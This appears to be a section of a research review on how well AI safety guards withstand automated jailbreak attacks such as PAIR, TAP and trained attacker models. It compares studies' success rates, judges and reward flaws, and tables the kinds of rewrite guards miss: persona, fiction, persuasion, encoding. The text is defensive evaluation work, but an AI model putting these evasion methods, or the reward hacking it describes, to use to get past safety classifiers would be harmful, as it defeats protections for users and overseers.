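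The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus fit the full budget. With the guard, PAIR's success rate went from 78% to 76% on GPT-4o and from 24% to 48% on Claude 3 Opus. A guard that only withholds answers cannot make Claude more likely to give them, so something else probably changed between the two sets of runs. The unexplained increase of 12 requests on Claude is larger than any effect the guard had on TAP.

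The choice of judge also affects guarded runs more than unguarded ones. Suppose the judge marks 100 answers as cake recipes, but only 85 of them are. If the guard blocks 60 of the real recipes and none of the others, 40 answers get through, and 15 of them are the judge's mistakes. The error rate among apparent successes rises from 15% to 37.5%, although the judge is no worse than before. GPT-4 graded the guarded runs in the table, and its grades were already too generous without a guard, so the guarded rates probably overstate the harm that got through.

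These results also come from retired or long-superseded models, and even the unguarded success rates depend heavily on the test conditions. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran TAP without a guard on 100 requests from another public collection, with 80 queries per request. They graded the answers with the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. TAP succeeded on 36% of requests against GPT-4o, compared with 94% in the table, and on 34% against Llama 2, compared with 4% in the table. It succeeded on 17% against the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

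Luo and Han also sent each request 80 times in its original wording. This succeeded on 11% of requests against GPT-4o and 9% against Claude Sonnet 4, so TAP's rewriting helped on both. But on Vicuna, repetition reached 98% and TAP 75%. TAP's 100% against guarded Vicuna is therefore weak evidence that its rewriting was skilful, since almost every request succeeded against Vicuna itself without rewriting.

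### PAIR with a second classifier in the stopping rule

In December 2024, Wang and colleagues adapted PAIR to search for prompts that beat a particular guard. Their policy forbade a single, narrowly defined kind of dangerous help, which made it possible to write a precise grading rubric. The search continued until the guard labelled an exchange safe while a second classifier, which they had built, labelled it unsafe.

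The second classifier kept the loop from stopping at a refusal or a harmless answer. It only flagged possible breaches, and people decided which were real. They couldn't read everything, so Wang and colleagues used a count of alarming words to sample the answers most likely to be harmful, and some breaches may have gone unread.

The attackers had what the paper calls grey-box access. They knew the instructions given to the target model and the guard, and could see the probabilities of the most likely output tokens, but not the models' weights. Wang and colleagues gave them this much access, reasoning that a defence that withstands it would probably also withstand attackers who can only send messages to a deployed system.

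The loop itself used little of this access. GPT-4o was the attacker model, and each search started from one of 31 prompts that had already worked against GPT-3.5. Pairing each prompt with each of 25 objectives gave 775 searches, each run for five rounds against existing guards. After each failure, the attacker model received the target model's answer, scores from Wang and colleagues' own classifiers and the count of alarming words. The description of this feedback doesn't mention the verdict of the guard under test. When that guard was Llama Guard 2, its verdict may have reached the attacker model only indirectly, through the search continuing.

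The results use the measure introduced earlier, the share of harmless requests that a guard would refuse once its threshold is low enough to catch every confirmed breach. A share above 5% counts as a defeat for the guard. The table compares the loop with three other attacks: finished prompts, which are 321 existing jailbreaks; random search, which uses the guard's token probabilities to find a string that lowers its score; and injection, which uses handwritten text that confuses the guard about which part of its input to classify.

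| Guard | Finished prompts | PAIR | Random search | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short instructions | 0% | 5.83% | 38.26% | 37.88% |
| Llama Guard 2, full instructions | 0% | 6.45% | 23.47% | 36.52% |
| HarmBench classifier, Mistral | 0% | 0.35% | 100% | 30.68% |
| HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 | 0% | 0.25% | 30.56% | 65.09% |
| HarmBench classifier, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | not tested | 100% |

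Wang and colleagues describe Llama Guard 2 as significantly compromised by PAIR, but both versions only slightly exceeded the threshold, and neither would have exceeded a threshold of 7%. PAIR was much less effective against the HarmBench classifiers. This could be because they read only the target model's answer, while Llama Guard 2 also reads the prompt, so a misleading prompt can influence its verdict directly. However, the classifiers also differ in their training and base models.

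Good results against PAIR were a poor guide to results against the other attacks. The Mistral classifier would have had to refuse 0.35% of harmless requests to stop everything PAIR found, but all harmless requests to stop random search. The GPT-4o classifier did best against PAIR and worst against the injection. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor result against the injection to its greater ability, which they think brought new vulnerabilities.

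The guard that Wang and colleagues built, which asks GPT-4o to work through a checklist before classifying the exchange, has a different weakness. They ran PAIR against it for ten rounds per search, with two target models, and human graders found no breach in thousands of attempts. But one of the 321 finished prompts, written by a person, broke it consistently. The guard has no adjustable threshold, so it could catch that prompt only by refusing everything, which is why its score on the finished prompts is 100%.

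The loop and the finished prompts therefore beat different guards. Llama Guard 2 caught every breach among the finished prompts but narrowly failed against the loop. Wang and colleagues' guard missed some breaches among the finished prompts but withstood the loop. In an earlier public challenge, participants made more than 3,000 attempts against Wang and colleagues' guard and found six attacks that worked, which helped the team revise the guard's instructions.

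Neither this experiment nor the one by Mehrotra and colleagues includes a matched set of searches in which the attacker model gets no sign of the guard's reaction. Both show that a loop can find prompts that pass a guard, but how much the guard's reaction contributed is still unknown.

### Why the verdict cannot also measure success

The guard's verdict is an unreliable measure of whether an attack has succeeded, though using it would avoid the need for a separate judge. As explained earlier, a guard that grades the answers it filters looks perfect, and treating every safe verdict as a success counts harmless rewrites as successful attacks.

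Harmless rewrites are especially likely when the search optimizes for a safe verdict. If the guard is good, harmful prompts that pass are hard to find, so the easiest way to get a safe verdict is to ask for something safe. An accurate guard can then appear to have a high evasion rate because its correct verdicts on harmless rewrites are counted as evasions.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, measured how often text optimized to pass a guard also obtains a harmful answer. Their method adds text to a harmful request from HarmBench one token at a time, rather than using a refinement loop. At each step, a language model proposes likely next tokens, scoring functions rank the resulting texts, and the best 30 go on to the next step.

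Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the attack on 200 requests. Every version included a score for readability. Two other scores were optional, one based on the probability that Llama Guard 3 would output "safe" and the other on how likely the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, was to begin a compliant answer. The HarmBench classifier graded the target model's answers.

| What the search optimized, besides readability | Guard says "safe" | Answer is harmful | Both |
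|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the guard | 79.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Getting an answer from the target model | 6.5% | 73.5% | 3.5% |
| Both | 70.0% | 35.0% | 30.0% |

Text optimized only to pass the guard passed it for 158 of the 200 requests, but also obtained a harmful answer in only seven cases. Zhang and colleagues found that the added text may redefine the instruction, so that the target model no longer carries out the original request. This version produced no more harmful answers that got past the guard than the version that ignored the guard, even though it passed the guard most often of the three.

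Searching for prompts that would both pass the guard and draw a harmful answer lowered the evasion rate by nine percentage points but raised the real success rate more than eightfold. Even so, fewer than half of the prompts that passed the guard produced a harmful answer. Because the method reads the guard's token probabilities, an attacker who sees only verdicts would probably pass less often than these figures suggest. The gap between passing the guard and getting a harmful answer doesn't depend on access to those probabilities.

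A test of the layered defence in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found the same problem with a simpler attack. The defence first compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks, then has a model inspect it, and only then lets the target model answer. The attacker model, GPT-4o-mini, replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping work on each prompt as soon as it no longer resembled anything in the store.

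Of the 1,440 rewritten prompts, 232 (16.1%) passed the comparison with the store. Only 48 (3.3%) then passed the inspecting model, and 20 (1.4%) obtained a harmful answer from the target. Rewriting to beat the first check made the attack less effective overall, since 6.9% of the original prompts had passed the inspecting model and 4.9% had obtained a harmful answer. The attacker model received no feedback from the later stages, and an attacker with that feedback might well do better than 1.4%.

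A search can avoid this problem if its objective includes the original request. *CHASE* (2026), for instance, trains its attacker model on a bypass score multiplied by a score for preserving the request's intent, so a rewrite that changes the subject scores close to zero. Averaging the two scores could give the same rewrite half the maximum score. But the search may learn to exploit errors in any such score, so the final count of successes still needs an independent judge.

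A language model used as an independent judge may refuse to grade harmful text, and the tester must then decide how to count the refusal. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a comparison of seven safeguards, the grader refused 240 times. An attack written in fluent language accounted for 197 of these refusals, and in 152 of those 197 cases the attack turned out to have succeeded.

Counting every refusal to grade as a failed attack would have understated the attack's success by seven to nine percentage points for the affected safeguards. It would not have changed the result for the only guard model in the comparison, which blocked almost everything before it reached the grader and cut graded success from 74% to 3%. The guard's advantage over the other safeguards would therefore have looked smaller.

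Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring. This takes a lot of work, but successful attacks are usually a small fraction of all attempts. A tester who reads only the successful ones can still catch the errors that inflate a success rate, but won't find harmful answers that the judge missed.

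### Evidence on newer guards

*DARWIN* (2026), which develops an attack and a guard together, reports some of the highest success rates against current guards. Its attack succeeded on 99.7% of requests against Qwen3Guard and 99.2% against YuFeng-XGuard, apparently using an average of 2.7 and 3.7 queries, respectively. Against the chat model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same attack succeeded on 78.2% of requests with about 28 queries.

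*DARWIN* lists what appears to be a graded score for the answers beside each chat model's success rate, but only a success rate and a number of queries for the two guards. If success against a guard means a safe verdict, the figures show that prompts that pass these guards are easy to find, but not how many of those prompts would have obtained any help. The difference from Claude Sonnet 4.6 would then be unsurprising, because an attack on a chat model has to produce an answer.

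*SelfGrader* (2026) comes closer to repeating the experiment with TAP and Llama Guard. It places several guards in front of Llama 3 8B and tests them against three attacks, including TAP, that write new prompts using feedback from both the target model and the guard. Because Llama 3 8B is old and small, the design is more useful for comparing guards than for estimating how a current system would perform.

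Researchers disagree about whether such tests are demanding enough. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of guards and similar defences, classes TAP as an adaptive attack because it revises its prompts as it goes. Nasr and colleagues use "adaptive" for an attacker who changes strategy to counter a particular defence and devotes substantial resources to the search. They consider TAP and other general-purpose attacks, when run with few resources, neither adaptive nor sufficient. They tuned and scaled up several kinds of search against 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero.

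By that standard, Mehrotra and colleagues' test of Llama Guard was weak, because the attacker model kept its usual instructions and didn't know that a guard was there. Wang and colleagues came closer, with new instructions and starting prompts known to work on the target model, but most of their searches lasted only five rounds. Weak attacks cast far more doubt on the low success rates than on the high ones. If a weak attack gets past a guard, a stronger one presumably would too, but when it fails, as PAIR did against the HarmBench classifiers, an attacker who tries harder may still succeed.

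Tests on finished prompts are weaker still, because the attacker gets no second attempt after a block. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran TAP, PAIR and other attacks on 417 harmful requests with no guard present, then gave the prompts and answers to several guards. They counted an attack as successful only if it passed a check on the prompt and a check on the answer, and also satisfied a separate judge.

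Without a guard, TAP succeeded on 98% of the requests against the open model Mistral 7B. Llama Guard, checking both prompts and answers, let 8% of these exchanges through, so the success rate with the guard in place could not have exceeded 8%. By contrast, in another study with Llama Guard in the loop, TAP had a 100% success rate against Vicuna, a similarly compliant model. The studies used different requests, judges and guard placements, so the gap doesn't measure how much a second attempt helps.

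Guards also perform very differently on the same finished prompts. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared guards' verdicts with the majority vote of human graders. On TAP's prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.85, while ShieldGemma scored below 0.20. WildGuard's lead might shrink if TAP could react to its verdicts, because the loop would then keep the rewrites that WildGuard misses.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tested can be detected by at least one of their guards, and that earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks succeed in practice. The conclusion holds for attackers who don't react to the guard, and only when the operator runs the right guard for each attack. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming would have to run several guards at once, and would then block every harmless request that any one of them flags.

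## Attackers trained on the outcome

In PAIR and TAP, what the attacker model learns from a failed attempt stays in its context and is lost when the next search starts. Training instead changes the model's weights, so that it becomes more likely to write prompts like the successful ones. This requires a model whose weights the attacker can change and a reward, which is a number that scores each attempt. Training makes the model better at earning the reward, which may not be the same as beating the guard.

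### Why identical results teach nothing

Several attackers from 2026 learn by comparing attempts at the same request, a method known as group relative policy optimization. The attacker model writes a group of prompts for one request, and prompt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and prompts with a negative advantage less likely.

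Suppose again that an assistant must not give cake recipes. The attacker model makes four attempts per group, and an attempt earns 1 if it obtains a recipe and 0 if the guard blocks it.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| The guard blocks all four | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One attempt gets a recipe | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Two attempts get a recipe | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
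| All four get a recipe | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If the guard blocks all four prompts, every reward equals the average and the weights don't change, although the attacker has used four queries. Most groups end this way against a good guard. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, 66% of groups of eight would contain no successes, and at 1%, 92% would contain none.

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the target model reads. With standard training against a strongly defended target, the attacker's average reward stayed near zero. Its prompts also became less varied, converging on the few that had happened to work, which made it less likely to find another weakness.

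A graded reward can distinguish between attempts that all failed. If one answer names the ingredients and the other three are refusals, the rewards might be 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are almost the same as for one complete recipe and three failures. They would also be almost the same for rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, so small random variation in the grading can affect training as strongly as a real success. Grading doesn't help with prompts that an input guard blocks, because they all earn the same reward, as in TAP.

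### Red-TTT: training with a guard in place

In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B, during the attack. For each request, the model wrote eight prompts per round for 15 rounds, and training updated its weights after every round. The reward was graded, and the training gave extra weight to the best attempts because an attack needs only one success. Hu and colleagues reset the model to its original state before each new request.

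For one request against GPT-4.1 mini, the number of successes among the eight attempts in each round was 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4 over the first eight rounds. With a reward that recorded only success or failure, the model would have learned nothing from the first four rounds.

Hu and colleagues also trained the attacker model with one of three input guards in front of the target model, Llama 3 8B. A blocked prompt produced an empty answer, which counted as a failure. As a control, they drew the same number of prompts from the same attacker model without training it, a method called best-of-N. The table gives success rates on 200 HarmBench requests.

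| Guard | One attempt | 120 attempts, no training | 120 attempts, training | Lead from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 64.5% | 77.5% | 13.0 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.0% | 50.5% | 63.0% | 12.5 points |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 4.5% | 45.5% | 59.0% | 13.5 points |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 6.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 12.5 points |

The control is a matched set of attempts made without feedback, which the guarded tests of TAP and PAIR lacked. It shows that feedback still helps when a guard is present, by 25 to 27 requests out of 200. However, the control removes both the target model's answers and the guard's blocks, so it can't show how much the guard's reaction contributed.

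The trained attacker's near-constant lead is weak evidence that it learned to evade guards. The three guards lower the untrained attacker's success rate by 14, 19 and 15 percentage points, and the trained attacker's by 14.5, 18.5 and 15.5. If training had taught the model how to get past a particular guard, that guard would probably have lowered the trained attacker's rate by less. The whole lead could come from the trained attacker being better at getting answers out of Llama 3, which would help with or without a guard.

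Hu and colleagues argue instead that the evasion the model learned is not specific to one model family, because its lead is about the same for all three guards, though only Llama Guard 3 comes from the same family as the target model. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with the attacker having learned nothing specific to any guard. Distinguishing the two would require training one attacker without a guard and another with one, then comparing them on a target protected by that guard.

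Whether the trained attacker's lead over the control stays constant depends on how it is measured. Without a guard, training recovered 37% of the requests that the control failed on, but with any of the three guards it recovered only 25%. The relative increase in successes was instead larger with a guard, at 25% to 30%, than without one, at 20%.

Part of the lead may also come from training away the attacker model's own refusals, which has nothing to do with the target model and would help equally with or without a guard. On another request, the attacker model refused to write an attack in the early rounds, and the first success came in the eighth. Refusals are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because attacker models that don't refuse can still be poor attackers. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested attacker models against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench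 requests. Several models whose safety training had been removed succeeded on 2.5% to 52.5% of the requests, while models trained to attack succeeded on 72.5% to 90%.

The success rates in the guarded test are probably too high. They come from the HarmBench classifier, whose scores were also part of the training reward, so the attacker model may have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Hu and colleagues checked for this, but only in runs without a guard. On Llama 3, after they excluded answers that contained typical refusal phrases, training raised the success rate by 17 points as measured by the HarmBench classifier. The gain was 8 points when Gemini 3 Flash graded the same answers with the same instructions, and 5.5 points when it used a stricter rubric that required useful help. If the gain in the guarded test shrank in the same proportion, from 17 to 5.5, it would be about four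 points, or eight requests out of 200.

On another target, gpt-oss-20b, the trained attacker scored 47.5% when judged by the classifier but only 7.5% when judged by Gemini. The trained attacker still scored higher than the control on all four target models under both of Gemini's rubrics, so training does seem to improve the attacker, although the measured size of the improvement seems unreliable.

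The table is also a poor basis for choosing a guard. The trained attacker succeeded least often against Qwen3Guard, but Hu and colleagues don't report the guards' false positive rates.

### What the training costs, and how easily it fails

Each guarded search sent 120 prompts to the guard, or 24,000 for the 200 requests. This count excludes grading, part of which sends the target model's answer back to that model with a scoring rubric. Without a guard, grading could bring the calls to the target model to about 240 per request. On Llama 3 without a guard, the untrained attacker needed roughly 17 times as many attempts, or about 2,000 per request, to match the trained one. Hu and colleagues measured this ratio on only one target and don't claim it holds elsewhere.

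The result depends heavily on how the attacker is trained. When the standard advantage formula replaced Hu and colleagues' weighting, success on Llama 3 without a guard fell from 66% to 50%, close to the control's 49%. Most other changes to the method had a similar effect. A company that trains an attacker against its guard and sees no improvement may therefore have a badly trained attacker rather than a robust guard.

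In the same experiments, PAIR and TAP did far worse than the control, an untrained attacker that sampled repeatedly. With 120 attempts against Llama 3, PAIR succeeded on 15% of requests, TAP on 7%, and the control on 49%. Hu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that putting feedback in the context is less effective than training it into the weights. But a single attempt succeeded on 7.5%, so TAP's search added nothing, which is hard to reconcile with its results elsewhere. The small attacker model may have been unable to follow TAP's instructions.

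### Trained attackers tested without guards

Because Hu and colleagues reset the attacker model for every request, their experiment can't show whether skill at evasion carries over to new requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, kept one set of weights throughout. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AdvBench requests against GPT-4.1 and tested it on HarmBench. Its success rate with a single message rose from 33% to 79.5%, and it reached 61% to 68.5% against three target models not used in training. Skill at getting past a chat model's refusals evidently does carry over. The experiments didn't include a guard, so they don't show whether skill at getting past one would too.

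The trained model recast almost every request as fiction, and measures to keep its wording varied mostly produced superficial changes. Once one approach works, finding another does not increase the reward. A tester who runs such an attacker against a guard may therefore find the same weakness repeatedly and miss others.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attacker model of the same name, which mainly writes prompt injections. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. On scenarios kept out of training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. The test left out the defences that OpenAI runs around the model, so the result doesn't show how well a safety classifier would stop these attacks. Wallace and colleagues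 acknowledge that leaving out these defences inflates the attacker's success.

Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers trained against a fixed opponent did well against that opponent but worse against others. If guards behave like chat models in this respect, an attacker trained on one guard would be a poor test of other guards.

### False wins

Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained an attacker against guards for financial services, in a setting close to production. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) reports that manual checks of early evaluations had found attempts rewarded as wins even though the guard had not failed. The team therefore studied the reward rather than the attacks. Each run lasted 50 rounds, with 12 attempts at each of four goals per round, for a total of 2,400 attempts.

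The table sets their examples beside two from OpenAI's work.

| False win | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The required content is missing | The attacker model should slip a phone number past a privacy filter. It leaves the number out, and the filter finds nothing. | Liu and colleagues |
| A service fails | The guard is unavailable, and the message goes through unchecked. | Liu and colleagues |
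| The judge misreads a refusal | The target model refuses correctly, and the judge scores the refusal as a success. | Liu and colleagues |
| The judge credits the wrong violation | The goal is a cake recipe. The reply reveals someone's email address and phone number but no recipe. | Liu and colleagues |
| The prompt already contains the answer | The attacker model supplies the forbidden text and asks only for a translation. | Wallace and colleagues |
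| An automatic check is too crude | A rule forbids symbols and pictograms. The attacker model asks for a reply in Chinese, and the check counts the characters as a violation. | Wallace and colleagues |

Some of these are real faults that an operator would want to know about, such as messages going through unchecked when the guard is down or the assistant revealing phone numbers. But they are not evidence that rewriting beat the guard on the goal in question.

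A false win inflates an attack's measured success rate, and in training it also shapes the attacker's later attempts. If one attempt in a group of 12 earns a false win and the other 11 fail, its advantage is $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$, while each failure gets about −0.3. The formula gives a false win the strongest push when it is the only win in its group, which is most likely when the guard is good and real successes are rare. Liu and colleagues caution that a judge's mistake doesn't by itself prove that the attacker model has learned to exploit it.

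They propose three tests of a reward. **Informativeness** is whether the reward separates stronger attempts from weaker ones; if it doesn't, the attacker has nothing to learn from. **Validity** is whether the reward reflects something the guard did, rather than an outage or a missing phone number. **Goal integrity** is whether the attempt achieved the goal it was given, rather than producing some other violation.

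Improving a reward on one test can make it worse on another. If a block and a refusal earn the same reward, the attacker model gets no credit for progress past an input guard. The bank's design allows partial credit for passing, which makes the reward more informative. But it can also pull the attacker model towards harmless questions, as any reward for a safe verdict can. (The specialised systems in the study checked outputs, so the bank didn't use partial credit there.)

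An exact-match check for missing content rejects a phone number written in unusual characters, even though a person could still read it. On 800 prompts from the attacker model, a text-recognition model combined with a matching rule missed 19% of the values that were present and wrongly found 5% of those that were absent. For the same two errors, Claude Opus 4.8 had rates of 3.5% and 3%, and TypeSafe's Jev, a model built for making decisions rather than writing text, had rates of 3% and 2.5%.

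Liu and colleagues then looked for a model to replace Opus 4.8 as the judge of whether a reply broke the intended policy. They compared several models' verdicts with Opus's from earlier runs, treating Opus's as correct when calculating precision and recall. The first column of figures is calculated from the other three and does not appear in the study.

| Judge | Breaks in its test set, by Opus's labels | Agreement with Opus | Precision | Recall |
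|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | about 57% | 80.3% | 98.9% | 66.5% |
| CLM-8B | about 56% | 69.3% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| Laya, as released | about 21% | 52.7% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Laya, trained on Opus's labels | about 21% | 92.3% | 80.7% | 84.0% |

After training, Laya, a small open model, scored 12 points higher than Jev in agreement with Opus, but the two were evidently scored on different mixtures of cases. If Jev made errors at the same rates on a set with 21% breaks, it would agree with Opus about 92% of the time, the same as Laya.

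Agreement with Opus is a doubtful goal because Opus was sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues collected 274 cases in which Opus had credited a break but its own explanation suggested a different violation. One of the researchers confirmed by hand that the attacker had not achieved the goal in any of them. Jev rejected 223 of the 274, or 81%. It rejected only about a third of Opus's breaks overall, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. Nobody has measured how many genuine breaks it would reject, and a judge that rejects many of them would deny the attacker model credit for real successes.

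A judge built for a different purpose can fail completely. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a classifier that detects toxic language flagged three of 1,040 responses to an attack, but none of the 48 successful ones. Most of the successful responses gave harmful instructions in polite language. An attacker trained on that classifier's verdicts would have been rewarded only for failed attempts.

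Liu and colleagues haven't yet trained an attacker with a corrected judge, so the benefit of better rewards is still a prediction. Their evidence comes from one bank, and only one person reviewed the 274 cases. Because the team had picked those cases out as suspicious, the share of false wins among all rewarded attempts is unknown. They also don't report how often the attacker got past the bank's guards.

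## Which kinds of rewrite guards miss

Tests on finished prompts make it easier to see which kinds of rewrite guards miss, because every guard gets the same material.

### Five kinds and what each one hides

During training, a guard learns which features of a text are associated with a harmful label. Some are part of the request itself, while others, such as alarming words or blunt phrasing, often accompany it. A rewrite succeeds if it removes the features the guard relies on but keeps the request clear to the target model.

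| Kind of rewrite | What it changes | Cue the guard loses | What still gives the request away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | The words and sentence form | Typical vocabulary, the form of a direct request | The meaning, which stays the same |
| Persona or professional role | Who is asking, and why | The lack of any good reason to ask | The details requested, which are the same whoever asks |
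| Fictional or narrative framing | Whom the help seems to be for | A real person who wants real help | Whether the answer would work outside the story |
| Persuasion | The reasons given for helping | A hostile tone, a prompt that consists mostly of the request | The request that remains without the reasons |
| Surface disguise | Spelling, encoding or language, or the order of the parts | Readable key words | The decoded text, if the guard can decode it |

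Suppose again that an assistant must not give cake recipes. One attacker avoids the usual words, another claims to teach pastry-making, a third invents a scene where an old baker teaches an apprentice, a fourth pleads that a child's birthday depends on the answer, and a fifth writes in code. A guard that mainly looks for the word "cake" would miss most of these requests, but a guard trained on intent, meaning what a complete answer would let the user do, could flag all five because a complete answer to any of them would contain ingredients, quantities and a baking time.

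Intent is harder to judge when the policy has exceptions. If the company allows recipes for catering staff, the verdict depends on the user's job, which the guard can't verify. Some misses on professional framing therefore come from a weakness in the policy, and training the guard better can't fix them.

Persona rewriting involves more than adding a job title. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker model a description of a person and had it produce a tone, motive and pretext to suit that person. Earlier tools of this type combined fixed lists of risk categories and attack styles. The personas included a political strategist and a yoga instructor, and the method can also generate new ones. A language model scores how well a new persona suits the request from 0 to 1, and the new persona replaces the old one if it scores at least as high.

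Deng and colleagues found that personas could raise the attack success rate on HarmBench requests. The size of the increase depended on the persona and how the researchers used it. The targets were six chat models, so the results are evidence about refusals but only weak evidence about guards. Any unsafe answer also counted as a success, even if the rewrite had drifted from the original request.

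Real attacks often combine several kinds of rewrite. Schwartz and colleagues describe the prompts from their GAP algorithm as persuasive fictional scenarios, which fit two rows of the table. When a guard misses such a prompt, the cause may be the story, the persuasion or both. Testing the effect of persuasion alone would require versions of the same request with and without the added reasons.

### Paraphrase and the features that probes learn

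A plain paraphrase shouldn't affect a guard that judges intent, since the request keeps its meaning. The clearest evidence that some detectors depend on phrasing comes from probes, small classifiers that read a chat model's internal activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open chat models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets used in training.

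The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. Under the cake policy, a question about baking a cake might become a question about baking a loaf. Probes on three models flagged 64–79% of the harmless copies of AdvBench and HarmBench requests. After GPT-4o reworded these copies without changing their meaning, the probes flagged only 0–17%.

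The probes had evidently learned the form of the requests and, to some extent, their vocabulary. They flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the familiar collections.

The test used only paraphrases of harmless text, so it shows what the probes rely on but not how many harmful paraphrases they would miss. Another result suggests they would miss many. When given direct harmful requests from a collection they had not seen in training, the probes flagged between 0% and 43% of them, depending on the model and the training data. The same probes correctly passed 79–95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts, so they seem to treat most unfamiliar text as harmless, and a paraphrase is likely to be unfamiliar.

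The weakness seems to lie in the probes rather than the chat models. When asked directly whether a request was harmful, three of the chat models identified 96.5–99.8% of the harmful ones. Each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless collection, with at most 500 prompts from each. More varied examples might have made the probes less dependent on phrasing.

Guards such as Llama Guard are whole language models, so they may handle paraphrase better than probes do. The synonym test in *GuardrailAgent* is some evidence for this, since the inspecting model blocked most of the reworded prompts that had got past the store of known jailbreaks.

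### Prompts that loops wrote without a guard

Schwartz and colleagues tested several detectors on the finished prompts from TAP and GAP, which had rewritten 50 AdvBench requests with no guard in the loop. The table gives detection rates for these prompts, the original requests and two older kinds of attack. One appends a nonsense string optimized by an algorithm, and the other automatically varies jailbreak templates written by people.

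| Detector | Original requests | Nonsense suffixes | Varied templates | TAP | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 84% | 66.2% | 81.6% | 58% | 58% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 72.8% | 89.8% | 64% | 64% |
| Prompt Guard | 50% | 99% | 100% | 22% | 16% |
| Perplexity filter | 50% | 100% | 31.4% | 2% | 2% |

Llama Guard caught 42 of the 50 original requests and 29 of the TAP prompts, while Llama Guard 2 caught all 50 originals and 32 of the TAP prompts. The loops were designed to get answers from a chat model and had no information about any guard, so the lower detection rates were a by-product. Framing that makes a chat model more likely to answer a request apparently also makes a guard less likely to flag it.

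GAP found successful prompts more often than TAP did, but each of the two Llama Guards caught the same share of GAP's prompts as of TAP's. The number Prompt Guard caught differed by three prompts, too few to support the claim by Schwartz and colleagues that GAP's prompts are stealthier. Sharing memory between branches helped GAP's search with its objective, which did not include evading a guard.

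Prompt Guard missed half of the original requests, but it looks for signs of a jailbreak, and those requests contain none. Its results on the loops' prompts are more worrying, because those prompts are jailbreaks. It caught almost every nonsense suffix and varied template, so it recognises attacks that look unusual or follow a familiar pattern. The loops write fluent new text for each request, which does neither.

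The perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable, so it catches nonsense strings but misses fluent prompts. It also flagged half of the original requests, which are ordinary English sentences, so at this setting it would probably block a lot of harmless traffic too.

Nonsense suffixes also reduced detection by the Llama Guards, although they leave the harmful request readable. The columns are only roughly comparable, because the suffix and template attacks apparently used more prompts than the loops did. The suffix and template rates aren't multiples of 2%, so they can't come from sets of 50 prompts.

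Some of the missed TAP prompts may no longer have been harmful. If six of the 50 were harmless and Llama Guard correctly passed them, it would have caught 29 of the remaining 44, or 66%, and the fall from 84% would be 18 percentage points instead of 26. TAP's off-topic check removes many such rewrites, but probably not all.

### Templates, disguises and eight defences

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ACL conference, compared a wider range of attacks on nine chat models, using 160 forbidden questions. Attacks that revise the prompt could modify it up to 50 times per question. The eight defences included three versions of Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, a perplexity filter and a reminder to the chat model to behave responsibly. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers.

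The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the chat models, for attacks that represent different kinds of rewrite.

| Attack | No defence | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular human-written template | 62% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Nonsense suffix | 57% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| Encoding (Base64) | 16% | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| Translation into Zulu | 30% | 29% | 24% | 4% |
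| Splitting and synonyms (DrAttack) | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |

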